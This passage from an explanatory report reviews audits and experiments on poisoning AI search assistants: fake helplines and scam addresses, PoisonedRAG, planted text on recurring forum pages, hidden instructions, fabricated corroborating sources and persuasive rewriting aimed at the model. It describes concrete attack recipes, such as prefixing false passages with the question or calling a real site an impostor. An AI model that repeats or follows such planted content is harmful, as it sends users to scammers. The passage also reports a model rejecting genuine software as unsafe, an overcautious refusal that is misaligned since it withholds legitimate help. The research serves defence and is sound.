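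The 24 per cent figure applies only to queries that closely match a malicious page, because the researchers took their keywords from such pages. They also counted piracy, gambling and adult sites as harmful, so not every bad citation involved fraud. They excluded malicious pages that hackers had placed on otherwise harmless domains, so the audit does not cover abused hosts, where investigators have found many of the fake helplines.

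### Scam addresses without a search

An assistant can give out a scammer's web address even without searching the web. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested this with computer code, where a single address can determine who receives a user's money or passwords. They collected 28,570 pages from databases of known scam sites and had language models write programming requests related to each page's subject. Four models, in some cases the same ones that had written the requests, then wrote the code without web access. The researchers checked every address in the code with three services that detect malicious sites.

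On average, 4.24 per cent of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged. The models must have learned most of these addresses in training, although some requests named a scam site. As in the audit by Luo and colleagues, every request was based on a scam, so an ordinary programmer would probably see a lower rate.

The researchers also selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code and gave them to seven newer models. The share of requests that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3 per cent for a DeepSeek model. Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in normal use. Gemini's rate was low largely because it declined 40 per cent of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22 per cent were malicious, close to GPT-5's 25 per cent.

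About a quarter of the selected requests mentioned a scam address, but excluding them barely changes the results. GPT-5's overall rate, for example, falls from 22 to about 21 per cent. So the models supplied most of the addresses from memory.

Web search can evidently correct bad addresses as well as introduce them. When the researchers let GPT-4o search and told it to check the safety of every address, its rate on the selected requests fell from 50 to 29 per cent. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

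### Why small brands fare worst

In Podqi's audit, risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. Netcraft also noticed in 2025 that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global companies, but it gave no figures.

According to Netcraft, small companies appear less often in training data, so a model is more likely to invent a web address for them. Searching the web may not solve the problem, because small companies, like other rarely searched topics, have fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake one. Russell & Bromley is the extreme case because it has a familiar name but no official website.

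Questions about regional shops and international shipping produced risky sites in 16 per cent of answers, compared with 9 per cent overall. This is probably because a brand may have no Australian shop, for example, just as some companies have no support line. Podqi found that assistants sometimes made up regional sites for brands that had none, and a fraudster could also set up a fake one.

Some of the gap may come from how auditors classify sites. They might label an honest but obscure reseller of a small brand suspicious because it is harder to recognise than a department store. Netcraft's 2026 audit doesn't help settle this, because it covered only some of the largest brands. Its figure of 1.7 per cent may therefore understate the rate for customers of a local credit union.

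### Why the rates can't be pooled

| Audit | Questions | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer Interactive | Companies' phone numbers | Not on the company's service pages | 36% of numbers |
| Netcraft, 2025 | Login pages, without web search | Not owned by the brand | 34% of distinct domains |
| Podqi | Where to buy a brand | Impersonator, suspected counterfeiter or abandoned domain | 9% of answers |
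| Netcraft, 2026 | Login pages of large brands | Live malicious link | 1.7% of answers |
| Luo and colleagues | Keywords from known malicious pages | Malicious site cited without a warning | 24% of answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Coding tasks based on scam pages, without web search | Malicious address in the code | 4.2% of programs |

The average of these six figures, about 18 per cent, is not a meaningful rate because the audits count different things as bad and divide by different totals. In Netcraft's 2026 data, the same responses give a rate of 1.7 per cent if we count answers and 0.28 per cent if we count links.

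Error rates also depend on how refusals are counted. For *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), the agency Seer Interactive asked AI assistants 1,562 questions about itself. The assistants were accurate in 66 per cent of all responses, or 95.9 per cent excluding refusals. Only 2.8 per cent of all responses were inaccurate, but counting refusals as errors would raise that figure to 34 per cent.

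The choice of questions matters as much. None of the audits used a representative sample of what people ask. If Podqi had asked more about regional shops, its overall rate would have risen without any change in the assistants. Its 9 per cent rate applies only to its own list of questions, so we can't multiply it by the number of people who shop with ChatGPT to estimate how many see a risky site.

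The tests also span almost two years, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT when it still ran on GPT-4o, and Netcraft's first audit used GPT-4.1. These results show which mistakes were possible but are poor estimates of current error rates. The 2026 audits by Podqi and Netcraft give better estimates.

Most of the auditors sell related products or services. Podqi and Netcraft offer to find and remove sites that imitate their clients, Gen sells security software, and Seer Interactive sells services to improve how brands appear in AI answers. Ask Silver's checker is free, but the official warning based on its data recommends it. The influence of these interests is easiest to see in the headlines, such as Seer Interactive's claim that models give "incorrect" numbers 36 per cent of the time. Netcraft's 1.7 per cent is more credible, partly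 because a company that wanted to alarm its customers could have chosen a looser definition. The other two audits come from teams that work mainly at universities and have no such products, but their rates are also high because they started from known scams.

### How many of the errors come from planting

None of the audits shows what share of bad answers resulted from planted content, because the auditors mostly recorded only what the assistants wrote. Wrong numbers can have other causes, and a bad link may come from an outdated directory or from a scam site built for human visitors that the search happened to find.

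Netcraft attributes its 2026 results to generative engine optimization. It found that assistants passed on real phishing sites from the current web, but it did not show that anyone had designed those sites to target assistants. An ordinary phishing page that ranked well in search could have led to the same answer.

It can be hard to tell whether an assistant got malicious content from a web search or from its training data. In a well-documented theft in November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code from ChatGPT that sent the key to his digital wallet to a fraudster's address. Luo and colleagues attribute the code to ChatGPT's search feature and use the case to illustrate the danger of retrieving malicious pages. Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of what a model absorbs in training. The fraudsters had planted documentation for their fake service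 on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust, so the documentation could have reached the model either way.

To separate the causes, an auditor would have to save the pages an assistant retrieved and find out who published them. The study of paid placements in China could link some citations to a network because its researchers had already mapped it. Another method is to ask the same questions with search switched on and off. Netcraft's two audits loosely resemble that comparison, but they used different models, brands and definitions.

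Luo and colleagues established a cause in a separate test by planting the page themselves. They built an official website for an invented organisation and, about three weeks later, a rival site that claimed to be the real one and called the original untrustworthy. They then asked Perplexity about the organisation, using eight models. Every model treated the rival as the authentic source, and six used only its content. Because the organisation was invented, there was no other coverage to contradict the false site, so a fraudster imitating a well-known bank would have a harder task.

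## Experiments with false statements planted in retrieved pages

An audit can find a wrong answer but rarely shows what caused it. Researchers who plant the false statement themselves can test its effect by comparing an assistant's answers with and without it. To avoid misleading real people, they usually alter a private copy of the documents or search results. They therefore also decide how the false text reaches the model, and some make that step very easy for the attacker.

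### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for an effective planted text. The retrieval condition is that the system picks the text as one of the few passages it gives the model for a particular question. The generation condition is that a model that reads the text gives the attacker's chosen answer.

A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may not resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write a short false passage, such as one in which Tim Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI, and put the question in front of it. Because the system ranked passages by their similarity to the question, this was a simple way to make the passage rank highly.

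In the main test, the researchers took a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and added five texts for each question they targeted. Across 100 questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time.

There were only five planted texts among 2.7 million, but the model read just five passages per question, and on average 4.8 of those were planted. This left almost no room for correct information, so the 97 per cent figure mainly reflects how often the planted texts were retrieved.

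In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers left off the question at the front of each planted text. Planted texts then made up just under half of the five retrieved passages on average, and the attack still worked 69 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model can give the false answer even when genuine passages are present, although the average may include some questions for which the model saw only planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported effective attacks with a single planted text per question.

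Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the collection and knows the question in advance. An insider could add texts to a company's private documents, and anyone can edit Wikipedia. Anyone can also publish on the open web, but a new page has to rank well in a search engine that weighs much more than similar wording. Fraudsters can often guess the question, and many helpline PDFs already include the questions customers are likely to ask. They are less likely to guess the searches an assistant generates from that question.

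### Editable pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who adds a sentence to a public page that searches on the topic already return. This attacker doesn't need to create a page or know the user's wording. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, calls such pages the cheapest place to plant text.

Deep-research agents might seem hard to fool this way, because they run many searches and combine many sources. But that protects them only if the searches return different pages. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap with a score they call recurrence:

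ρ(u) = (questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves page u) ÷ (all questions on that topic)

For example, if an agent answers 11 questions about antivirus software and retrieves the same Reddit thread for 8 of them, the thread's recurrence is 8/11, or about 0.73.

The researchers asked three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. The agents used Google's results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model. User-generated pages made up 17 to 23 per cent of what the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that it retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

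The number of recurring pages an attacker could use varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling a contract with Comcast, the American cable company, but only one about weight-loss supplements.

Some of this overlap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers started from 16 questions and had a language model reword each one ten times, so most topics consist of 11 versions of the same question. They also chose topics that people tend to discuss on forums. The results show that an agent still finds the same few pages when a question is reworded, but they are weaker evidence of how often one page would reach people who ask different questions.

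### The two factors in a successful attack

Retrieving the page is only the first step, because the agent may still ignore the planted text. Zhang and colleagues split the chance of success accordingly:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

Exposure means that the search returned the altered page, including the planted text, to the agent. A mention means that the finished report named the business the text promoted. The last term is the chance of a mention among exposed cases. The formula would normally need another term for reports that named the business without exposure, but the researchers had invented the names and no such report appeared.

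Suppose 100 people ask about roadside assistance. The search returns the altered thread in 60 cases, and the agent names the fake company in half of those, so 30 people read about it. The success rate is 50 per cent when the search returns the thread and 30 per cent overall. An attacker could alter more pages so that searches return one more often, or write more persuasive text so that the agent names the company more often.

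To test this without changing live web pages, the researchers placed software between the agents and the search service. If the results included a target page, the software added to its snippet about 13 words promoting an invented business; otherwise, it left the results unchanged. They tried this with the most frequently retrieved user-generated page on each topic, with the top three, and with a whole forum section, such as one of Reddit's communities.

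| Pages altered | Agent | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| One | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| One | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three | Co-STORM | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Three | STORM | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Three | OmniThink | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| Whole forum | Co-STORM | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
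| Whole forum | STORM | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| Whole forum | OmniThink | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

When text was planted on a single page, 22 to 37 per cent of all reports named the invented business. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but this is the mention rate among exposed cases only, as the introduction correctly states. For an attack on an entire Reddit community, the overall rate was 20 to 51 per cent. The abstract instead gives 30 to 53 per cent, which comes from a different test that altered three full threads and also covers only exposed cases.

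Altering a whole forum instead of one page gave OmniThink more exposure to the altered text, but OmniThink named the business slightly less often. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, so it may have dropped text attached to less relevant threads. Co-STORM had no such filter and cited an altered page every time it received one.

The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. First, the researchers chose their targets from records of the agents' own searches, while a fraudster would have to guess them by searching Google. Second, they put the planted words straight into the snippet. Google decides which words of a page appear there, and it may never show a new comment far down a long thread.

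A further test addressed the second problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with roughly 130 planted words at the end. This placement put the attacker at a disadvantage, because software that shortens long pages tends to cut the end. The agents still named the business in 30 to 53 per cent of exposed cases and 18 to 31 per cent of all reports, although planted words made up at most 4 per cent of what they retrieved.

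Believability also affected how often the systems repeated planted claims. Once exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM named an invented brunch restaurant in 89 per cent of cases but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30 per cent, and STORM never named the cryptocurrency. Rates for single topics are rough, though. On cancelling Comcast, Co-STORM's rate was 41 per cent in the main test and 72 per cent in another test with planted text of about the same length.

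### A fake supplement

Zhang and colleagues next used a more varied set of 460 questions, adapted from forum posts about substances that American regulators have mostly not approved. They chose this subject because moderators of supplement forums had reported that people were already planting text to influence AI answers. They used Co-STORM and planted a sentence promoting a compound that doesn't exist.

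The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions, and 46 reports named the compound, or 10 per cent of the total. Zhang and colleagues call these recommendations, but they counted any report that contained the name. In their published example, the agent wrote that some users had switched to the compound and got better results. This is weaker than a recommendation, although a reader might well take it as advice.

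The overall rate was a third of Co-STORM's rate for one altered page in the main test. Nearly all of the drop came from exposure, which fell from 61 to 22 per cent. When Co-STORM received the text, it repeated it about as often as before (46 per cent, compared with 51). The lower exposure figure is probably the better estimate for an attacker who wants to reach people with many different questions.

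### Commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product. They couldn't intercept searches that run on a company's own servers, and they considered it unethical to post false text on the live web.

The researchers put the 176 questions to OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents and counted the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini, and 102 of these pages recurred within a topic. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages among 748 citations. The attack might therefore work much better on Gemini than on OpenAI's agent. But an agent can read a page without citing it, so citation counts don't measure how much planted text would reach either model.

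### What makes a passage convincing

Once a passage reaches the model, its wording affects whether the model's answer agrees with it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web paragraphs that disagreed about yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the answer took its side.

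Next, the researchers had a language model edit the paragraphs. Changes that tend to impress people, such as adding scientific references or a more objective tone, made no difference or lowered the win rate. Tying the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, and adding one opening line identifying the question was enough. Zou and colleagues used nearly the same trick to get their texts retrieved, so one simple edit may help with both of their conditions.

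The researchers also asked the models to rate how convincing paragraphs were, but the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed the models' answers. A developer therefore can't find out what will sway a model just by asking it.

These results come from 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2. The models received only two paragraphs, without web addresses, along with instructions to use nothing else. A search assistant usually has information about who published a page, and its training may already cover the subject. Even in 2023, GPT-4 was an exception to one finding, because its choices did not closely follow how similar a paragraph was to the question.

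More recent work still finds that relevance matters most. *What Gets Cited* (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models and found that topic match, price, recency and position had the most influence on which sources the models cited. Signs of trustworthiness had a smaller effect. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) calls relevance the most reproducible factor. But a model can cite a page without adopting its claims, so these findings don't directly measure how easily a falsehood spreads.

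### Tests on newer models

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of the top Google results with fabricated pages promoting a chosen product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it. They assumed the attacker's pages had already ranked, so the recommendation rates correspond to the second factor in Zhang and colleagues' formula.

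Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 per cent of cases. The highest rate was 31.4 per cent, for Gemini 3 Flash. The type of attack mattered as much as the model:

| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 0.3% |
| False claims hidden in the page's code | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search snippet only | 1.2% |
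| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while fabricated evidence often did. This is further reason to think that a scammer promoting a fake helpline would do better with a plain false statement than with hidden instructions.

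The researchers then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39 per cent with one source, 55 per cent with two different sources that appeared to agree, and 77 per cent with three. Extra copies of a single source made almost no difference, and neither did the position of the planted pages in the results. Position did matter in *What Gets Cited*, but that study looked at which source a model cited first.

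This is the best experimental support so far for ZeroFox's explanation of the helpline campaigns, which is that assistants accept a phone number because many sites repeat it. It also suggests that a fraudster gains more from a PDF, a forum post and a review that seem unrelated than from a hundred copies of the PDF. However, the evidence comes from one unusually vulnerable model, and others may respond less strongly.

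Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, kept the number of planted pages the same and changed only how credible they looked. Their agents searched a collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. In the crudest version, a personal or community post made the promotional claim. In the next, the claim appeared in a guide or review, and in the most elaborate version it came with ratings, certificates and customer feedback.

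Averaged over ten models, agents that had seen a planted page endorsed the fake brand 43 per cent of the time in the crudest version, 48 per cent in the middle one and 51 per cent in the most elaborate. Better presentation therefore added only eight percentage points to the rate for a bare assertion. One reason the bare assertion worked so often may be that the agents seldom checked it. Agents searched to verify the brand and then opened a new, independent page in only about 2 per cent of exposed cases.

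Anthropic's models performed very differently in the two studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero in the first, while Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fake brand in 30 to 52 per cent of exposed cases in the second. The tests differed as well as the models. Bi and colleagues counted even a weak endorsement such as "worth considering", and their questions were about shopping, where unfamiliar brands are common. A model has more reason to be careful with questions about health or money.

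Chen, Ren and colleagues found a similar gap within their study when they asked about add-ons for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly every attack in the main test, recommended installing a fabricated add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended one, but it also gave no useful answers to ten related questions without planted pages, and in eight of them it rejected the real software or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. A low attack success rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that a model would handle phone numbers well.

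### From an invented restaurant to a real company's number

The experiments on newer models, like Zhang and colleagues' tests, mostly involved questions with many acceptable answers. A model that lists five brunch restaurants can add a sixth without contradicting anything. But when a traveller asks for the phone number of the airline Swiss, a planted number conflicts with the real one if both are in the model's context. Success at promoting a restaurant doesn't show that an attacker could get the model to give the planted number instead of the real one.

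Zhang and colleagues included questions asking for the customer service numbers of Amazon and of Xfinity, Comcast's internet brand, but did not test fake support numbers for these companies. They instructed the model that wrote the planted text not to impersonate customer support or real companies, so it promoted invented businesses such as a cancellation service called CancelEase. On the Amazon and Comcast topics, the agents named the invented business in 29 to 62 per cent of cases where they were exposed to the planted text.

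That result is relevant to a slightly different fraud, in which a fake cancellation service could charge a fee or ask for the customer's password without claiming to be Xfinity. Even if the assistant gave Xfinity's real number in the same answer, some customers would choose the service that promised to spare them the call.

PoisonedRAG replaced established facts with false statements in a model's answers, but only when planted text made up nearly all of the retrieved text. Scammers could do something similar with a fake support number for a company that publishes none, though they would find it harder to crowd out a large airline's contact page.

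The model's own knowledge may also help. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), outside evidence is more persuasive when it supports an answer the model already favours. A model that has learned a major bank's number might therefore resist a false one, but it would lack that protection for a small credit union whose number it had never seen. Prior knowledge is an unreliable defence, though. The same paper finds that a model can check a proposed answer and explicitly reject it, yet still let it determine the final answer.

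Some evidence comes from commercial chatbots on the live web. The Chinese television investigation of March 2026 invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials about it. As Bi and colleagues recount, several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, so they must have retrieved the fake pages and relied on them. But the broadcast gives no success rate, and the chatbots only had to add the Apollo-9 to an open-ended list.

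A direct test of helpline fraud would show a model a company's real contact page alongside one or more pages with a false number, and record which number the model gave. The test would also need to include companies with no phone line.

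## Experiments on writing pages that assistants prefer

A real helpline page and a fake one compete for the same place in an assistant's answer. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of competition using product pages. They rewrite one seller's page, leave the others unchanged and check whether the model's choice changes.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), who named generative engine optimization (GEO), ran the first large experiment, reported in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and tried nine ways of rewriting one of the five. They then measured that page's share of the words in the answer, giving less weight to words that appeared later. The share was 19.3 per cent without rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2 per cent and adding statistics to 25.2, while repeating keywords, an old SEO trick,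 lowered it to 17.7.

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is the main source of a popular claim that GEO makes a page up to 40 per cent more visible. The rise doesn't mean that a search would find the page more often, because the researchers had already given the page to the model. Pages also gained share at the expense of other pages. When pages added citations, the fifth-ranked page's share rose by 115 per cent and the first-ranked page's fell by 30 per cent.

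Two other early papers tried to move a product up a model's list of recommendations. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used a model's internal workings to compute a string of text that, when added to a product's page, made the product the model's top choice. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) used trial and error. One model proposed text, and they kept what improved the product's place in the target model's rankings. Products rose about three places when a Perplexity model was given the pages' addresses directly. All three papers show that wording can change a model's choice, but newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so they don't show how much wording matters today.

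### Promoting one seller and demoting another

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked two working products, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news stories, and added text aimed at the model to some of them. On one camera page, they hid this text in tiny white letters. The new pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so in most tests the researchers told the assistant which website to search.

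When neither page contained an attack, Copilot always recommended both of two similar invented cameras. When one page contained an attack, Copilot recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the gap arose entirely because it recommended the rival less often. In another test, an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9 per cent.

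Most of these attacks were hidden instructions, which current models resist better, so the rates are probably out of date. But sometimes the researchers needed no instructions and only had to address the chatbot by name and praise the product. Echoing the user's request also helped. The attacker's camera was the only one mentioned in 36 per cent of answers when the attack text did this, and in at most 9 per cent when it didn't.

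An attacker can also plant the text on a third party's page. The researchers put instructions on one invented news site to promote a second and suppress the rest. This worked on Copilot at most 25 per cent of the time, whereas instructions on a product's own page worked at least 95 per cent. But in 80 per cent of the successful cases, Copilot didn't mention the page with the instructions, so a user would have had trouble tracing the cause.

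The test closest to helpline fraud involved the researchers' own laboratory. The lab's official website was the top search result for its name, and its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, also ranked highly. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source and that the official website belonged to an impostor. They then asked Perplexity an ordinary question about the lab ten times with each of three models, without telling it where to search.

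The models read the GitHub page in 23 of the 30 runs, and each time they repeated that it was the most reliable source. In 17 of those 23 runs they didn't cite the official website, and in four others they cited it only to warn against it. A fraudster with a page on a reputable host could use the same method to discredit a company's real website, provided the page already ranked in searches for the company's name.

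### Why sellers join in

Nestaas and colleagues also had four sellers compete and varied how many of them used an attack. The sellers faced what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A seller who wasn't attacking could gain by starting, however many rivals already were, but with more attackers, everyone's recommendation rate fell below its level when nobody attacked.

The table below shows a version with two sellers, using invented figures. Each figure is the share of answers that recommend a given seller. An answer can recommend both sellers or neither.

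| | B plays fair | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays fair** | A 60%, B 60% | A 20%, B 90% |
| **A attacks** | A 90%, B 20% | A 35%, B 35% |

If B doesn't attack, A can go from 60 to 90 per cent by attacking. If B attacks, A still does better by attacking, getting 35 per cent instead of 20. B has the same choice, so both attack and get 35 per cent each, though each would have had 60 if neither had attacked.

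When two sellers both attack, both can lose because the assistant may recommend fewer products overall. If it always recommended exactly one product, two equally matched sellers would each get half the recommendations whether or not they both attacked, so they would lose only what they spent on the attack. In the experiment, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

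If the penalty for attacking averaged more than 30 percentage points, for instance because search engines removed the seller's pages, a seller would do better to play fair whatever its rival did. Such a penalty might deter a shop with a reputation to protect, but probably not a fraudster who can quickly set up another website.

Helpline fraud is also more one-sided than competition between sellers, because an airline is unlikely to respond to a fake helpline by hiding instructions on its own contact page. The fraudster can therefore remain the only attacker, which is the most profitable position in the table.

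*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a 2025 experiment, C-SEO Bench, in which ordinary rewriting helped less as more pages adopted the same method. Even when only one page was rewritten, just three of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved its position. Moving a page higher in the model's context did more than most rewrites.

### How much wording is worth

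Each team had used its own data and scoring, so nobody could say which method worked best. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, put 15 methods through one test. A model ranked lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, by their descriptions. The researchers then changed one description and had the model rank the list again. They used ten random orders each time, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They scored each method by how far it moved the item:

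gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

An item that moves from last to first scores 1, and one that doesn't move scores 0. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It also shows the gain as the number of places moved up in a list of ten.

| Method | Average gain | Places gained | Items moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text computed from the model's internals (best of three methods) | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
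| One persuasive passage, written without feedback | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Rewriting to add quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Rewriting in several styles at once | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Trial and error against the ranking model | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |

These gains are modest, and on GPT-4o-mini no method gained a full place on average. Pfrommer and colleagues' trial-and-error approach performed best. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method gained only about a tenth of a place on one of the datasets released with it. Access to a model's internals therefore seems to help less than a good rewrite, though this may be partly because the attackers didn't know the exact instructions the model would receive in the test.

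Persuasive rewriting is also hard to filter out. Nimase and colleagues used another model to flag descriptions that seemed designed to influence a ranking. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the originals, it caught only 10 per cent of the rewrites in an authoritative tone and 31 per cent of those that combined several styles.

The scoring procedure mattered more than most of the differences between methods. Nimase and colleagues scored texts produced by one method, StealthRank, with its creators' software and then scored the same texts with the shared test. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05.

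This is a reason for caution about the much larger effects that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They took lists of ten products from Amazon, added text to the last product in each list and asked four models to rank the products. Their method, CORE, moved the last product to first place 80.3 per cent of the time on average when they used the best strategy for each case. A fake review in which a customer had compared the product with the alternatives worked best on Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, while a reasoned comparison worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4.

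CORE could revise the text repeatedly based on how the same model ranked the same ten products. A seller on the open web doesn't know which other pages an assistant will retrieve, so can't tailor a review to beat them as precisely. CORE's authors may also have a commercial interest, since their University of Illinois lab says that TopCited.AI, a GEO platform, grew out of its work.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers saved the web pages that Claude found for a recommendation question, edited one to favour a real business and gave the set back to the model. An attacking model had up to 20 attempts in each trial. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked again about 80 per cent of the time in fresh sessions. However, the trials covered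 only eight combinations of question and model, so the average might be quite different for other questions.

Ready-made ranked lists and plain claims about a business's ranking generally worked better than commands. The vendors who sell placements on Chinese platforms publish many such lists.

### When a search has to find the page first

Most of these experiments gave the model the page or told the assistant where to look. A rewrite that a model prefers is useless if it makes the page harder to find.

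Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, tested rewritten pages in a complete search pipeline. It searched 171,003 web pages for matching words, reranked the results and passed the top ten to GPT-5-mini, which wrote an answer with citations. The researchers rewrote the main text of a page that had reached the model, put the page back in the collection and reran the query. On average across ten rewriting methods, the page became 9 per cent less likely to make the top 20 search results, 16 per cent less likely to survive reranking and 6 per cent less likely to be cited. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", so the page no longer matched what people type.

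The test was somewhat biased against rewriting. Every page started among the ten that reached the model, so a rewrite could push a page out but never bring one in. The rewriting model also wasn't given the query, whereas a scammer with a fake helpline can guess it. The loss at the search stage was smaller when the search compared meanings, either alone or along with words.

Changing a page's title, headings and description, but not its main text, made it 22 per cent more likely to reach the top 20 but only 2 per cent more likely to be cited. Kim and colleagues then designed edits for each stage of the pipeline, which raised the citation rate from 50 to 58 per cent. Wording can therefore help a page both to be found in search and to be cited in the answer, but the writer has to consider the search engine as well as the model.

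In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam pages that used black-hat SEO. Each page had appeared in Google's top 50 for a particular query, and the researchers put the same queries to nine assistants. In 99.78 per cent of cases, the assistant's final references didn't include the spam page. Most of the filtering happened during retrieval. When an assistant ran a search, its results left out the spam page 98.2 per cent of the time.

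One reason is that assistants rewrite queries. When the researchers entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98 per cent no longer brought up the spam page, and even a small change of wording was often enough. ChatGPT also didn't search for 76 per cent of the queries, because it refused the request or, more often, didn't treat the words as a search.

The 99.78 per cent figure probably overstates how well assistants recognise spam. The researchers chose the pages because they ranked on Google for one exact query, and many honest pages would also drop out of the results if the query or search engine changed. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites an audit in which Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini had only 11 to 18 per cent of their links in common. Measuring spam filtering alone would require comparing the spam with honest pages from the same Google results.

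Helpline campaigns also use old SEO methods, yet their phone numbers do reach users. The test queries in this experiment were either terms for illegal goods and services or trending topics unrelated to the spam page, so the assistants had good reason to refuse the query or discard the page. By contrast, a question about an airline's phone number is harmless, and the scammer's page appears to answer it. Many helpline pages also repeat the question in several forms, so they are less likely to drop out of the search results when an assistant rewrites it.

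Chen, Hong and colleagues also found that most of the assistants favoured well-known domains, and that ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50 per cent higher than Google's. This preference keeps out spam on obscure websites but helps a fraudster who has put a PDF on a university's server, and the researchers warn about compromised high-ranking sites. They did not test AI Overviews, the feature that appears most often in reports of fake helplines, because it wasn't reliably available.

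In a second experiment, the same team wrote pages specifically for assistants. They built 450 websites for invented products, including 50 plain ones for comparison. Two techniques stood out: filling a page with the searches an assistant was likely to generate, and breaking the text into short pieces. Pages using these techniques made up 20 and 28 per cent, respectively, of the planted pages that Perplexity returned, compared with 7 per cent for the plain pages. Helpline PDFs have much the same features as the pages written for assistants.

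However, the researchers restricted these searches to their own domain, so their pages competed only with one another. The results suggest which kind of planted page works best, but not whether it could outrank a genuine one. The ChatGPT and Gemini models in the test refused to open the pages.

### Questions that few pages answer

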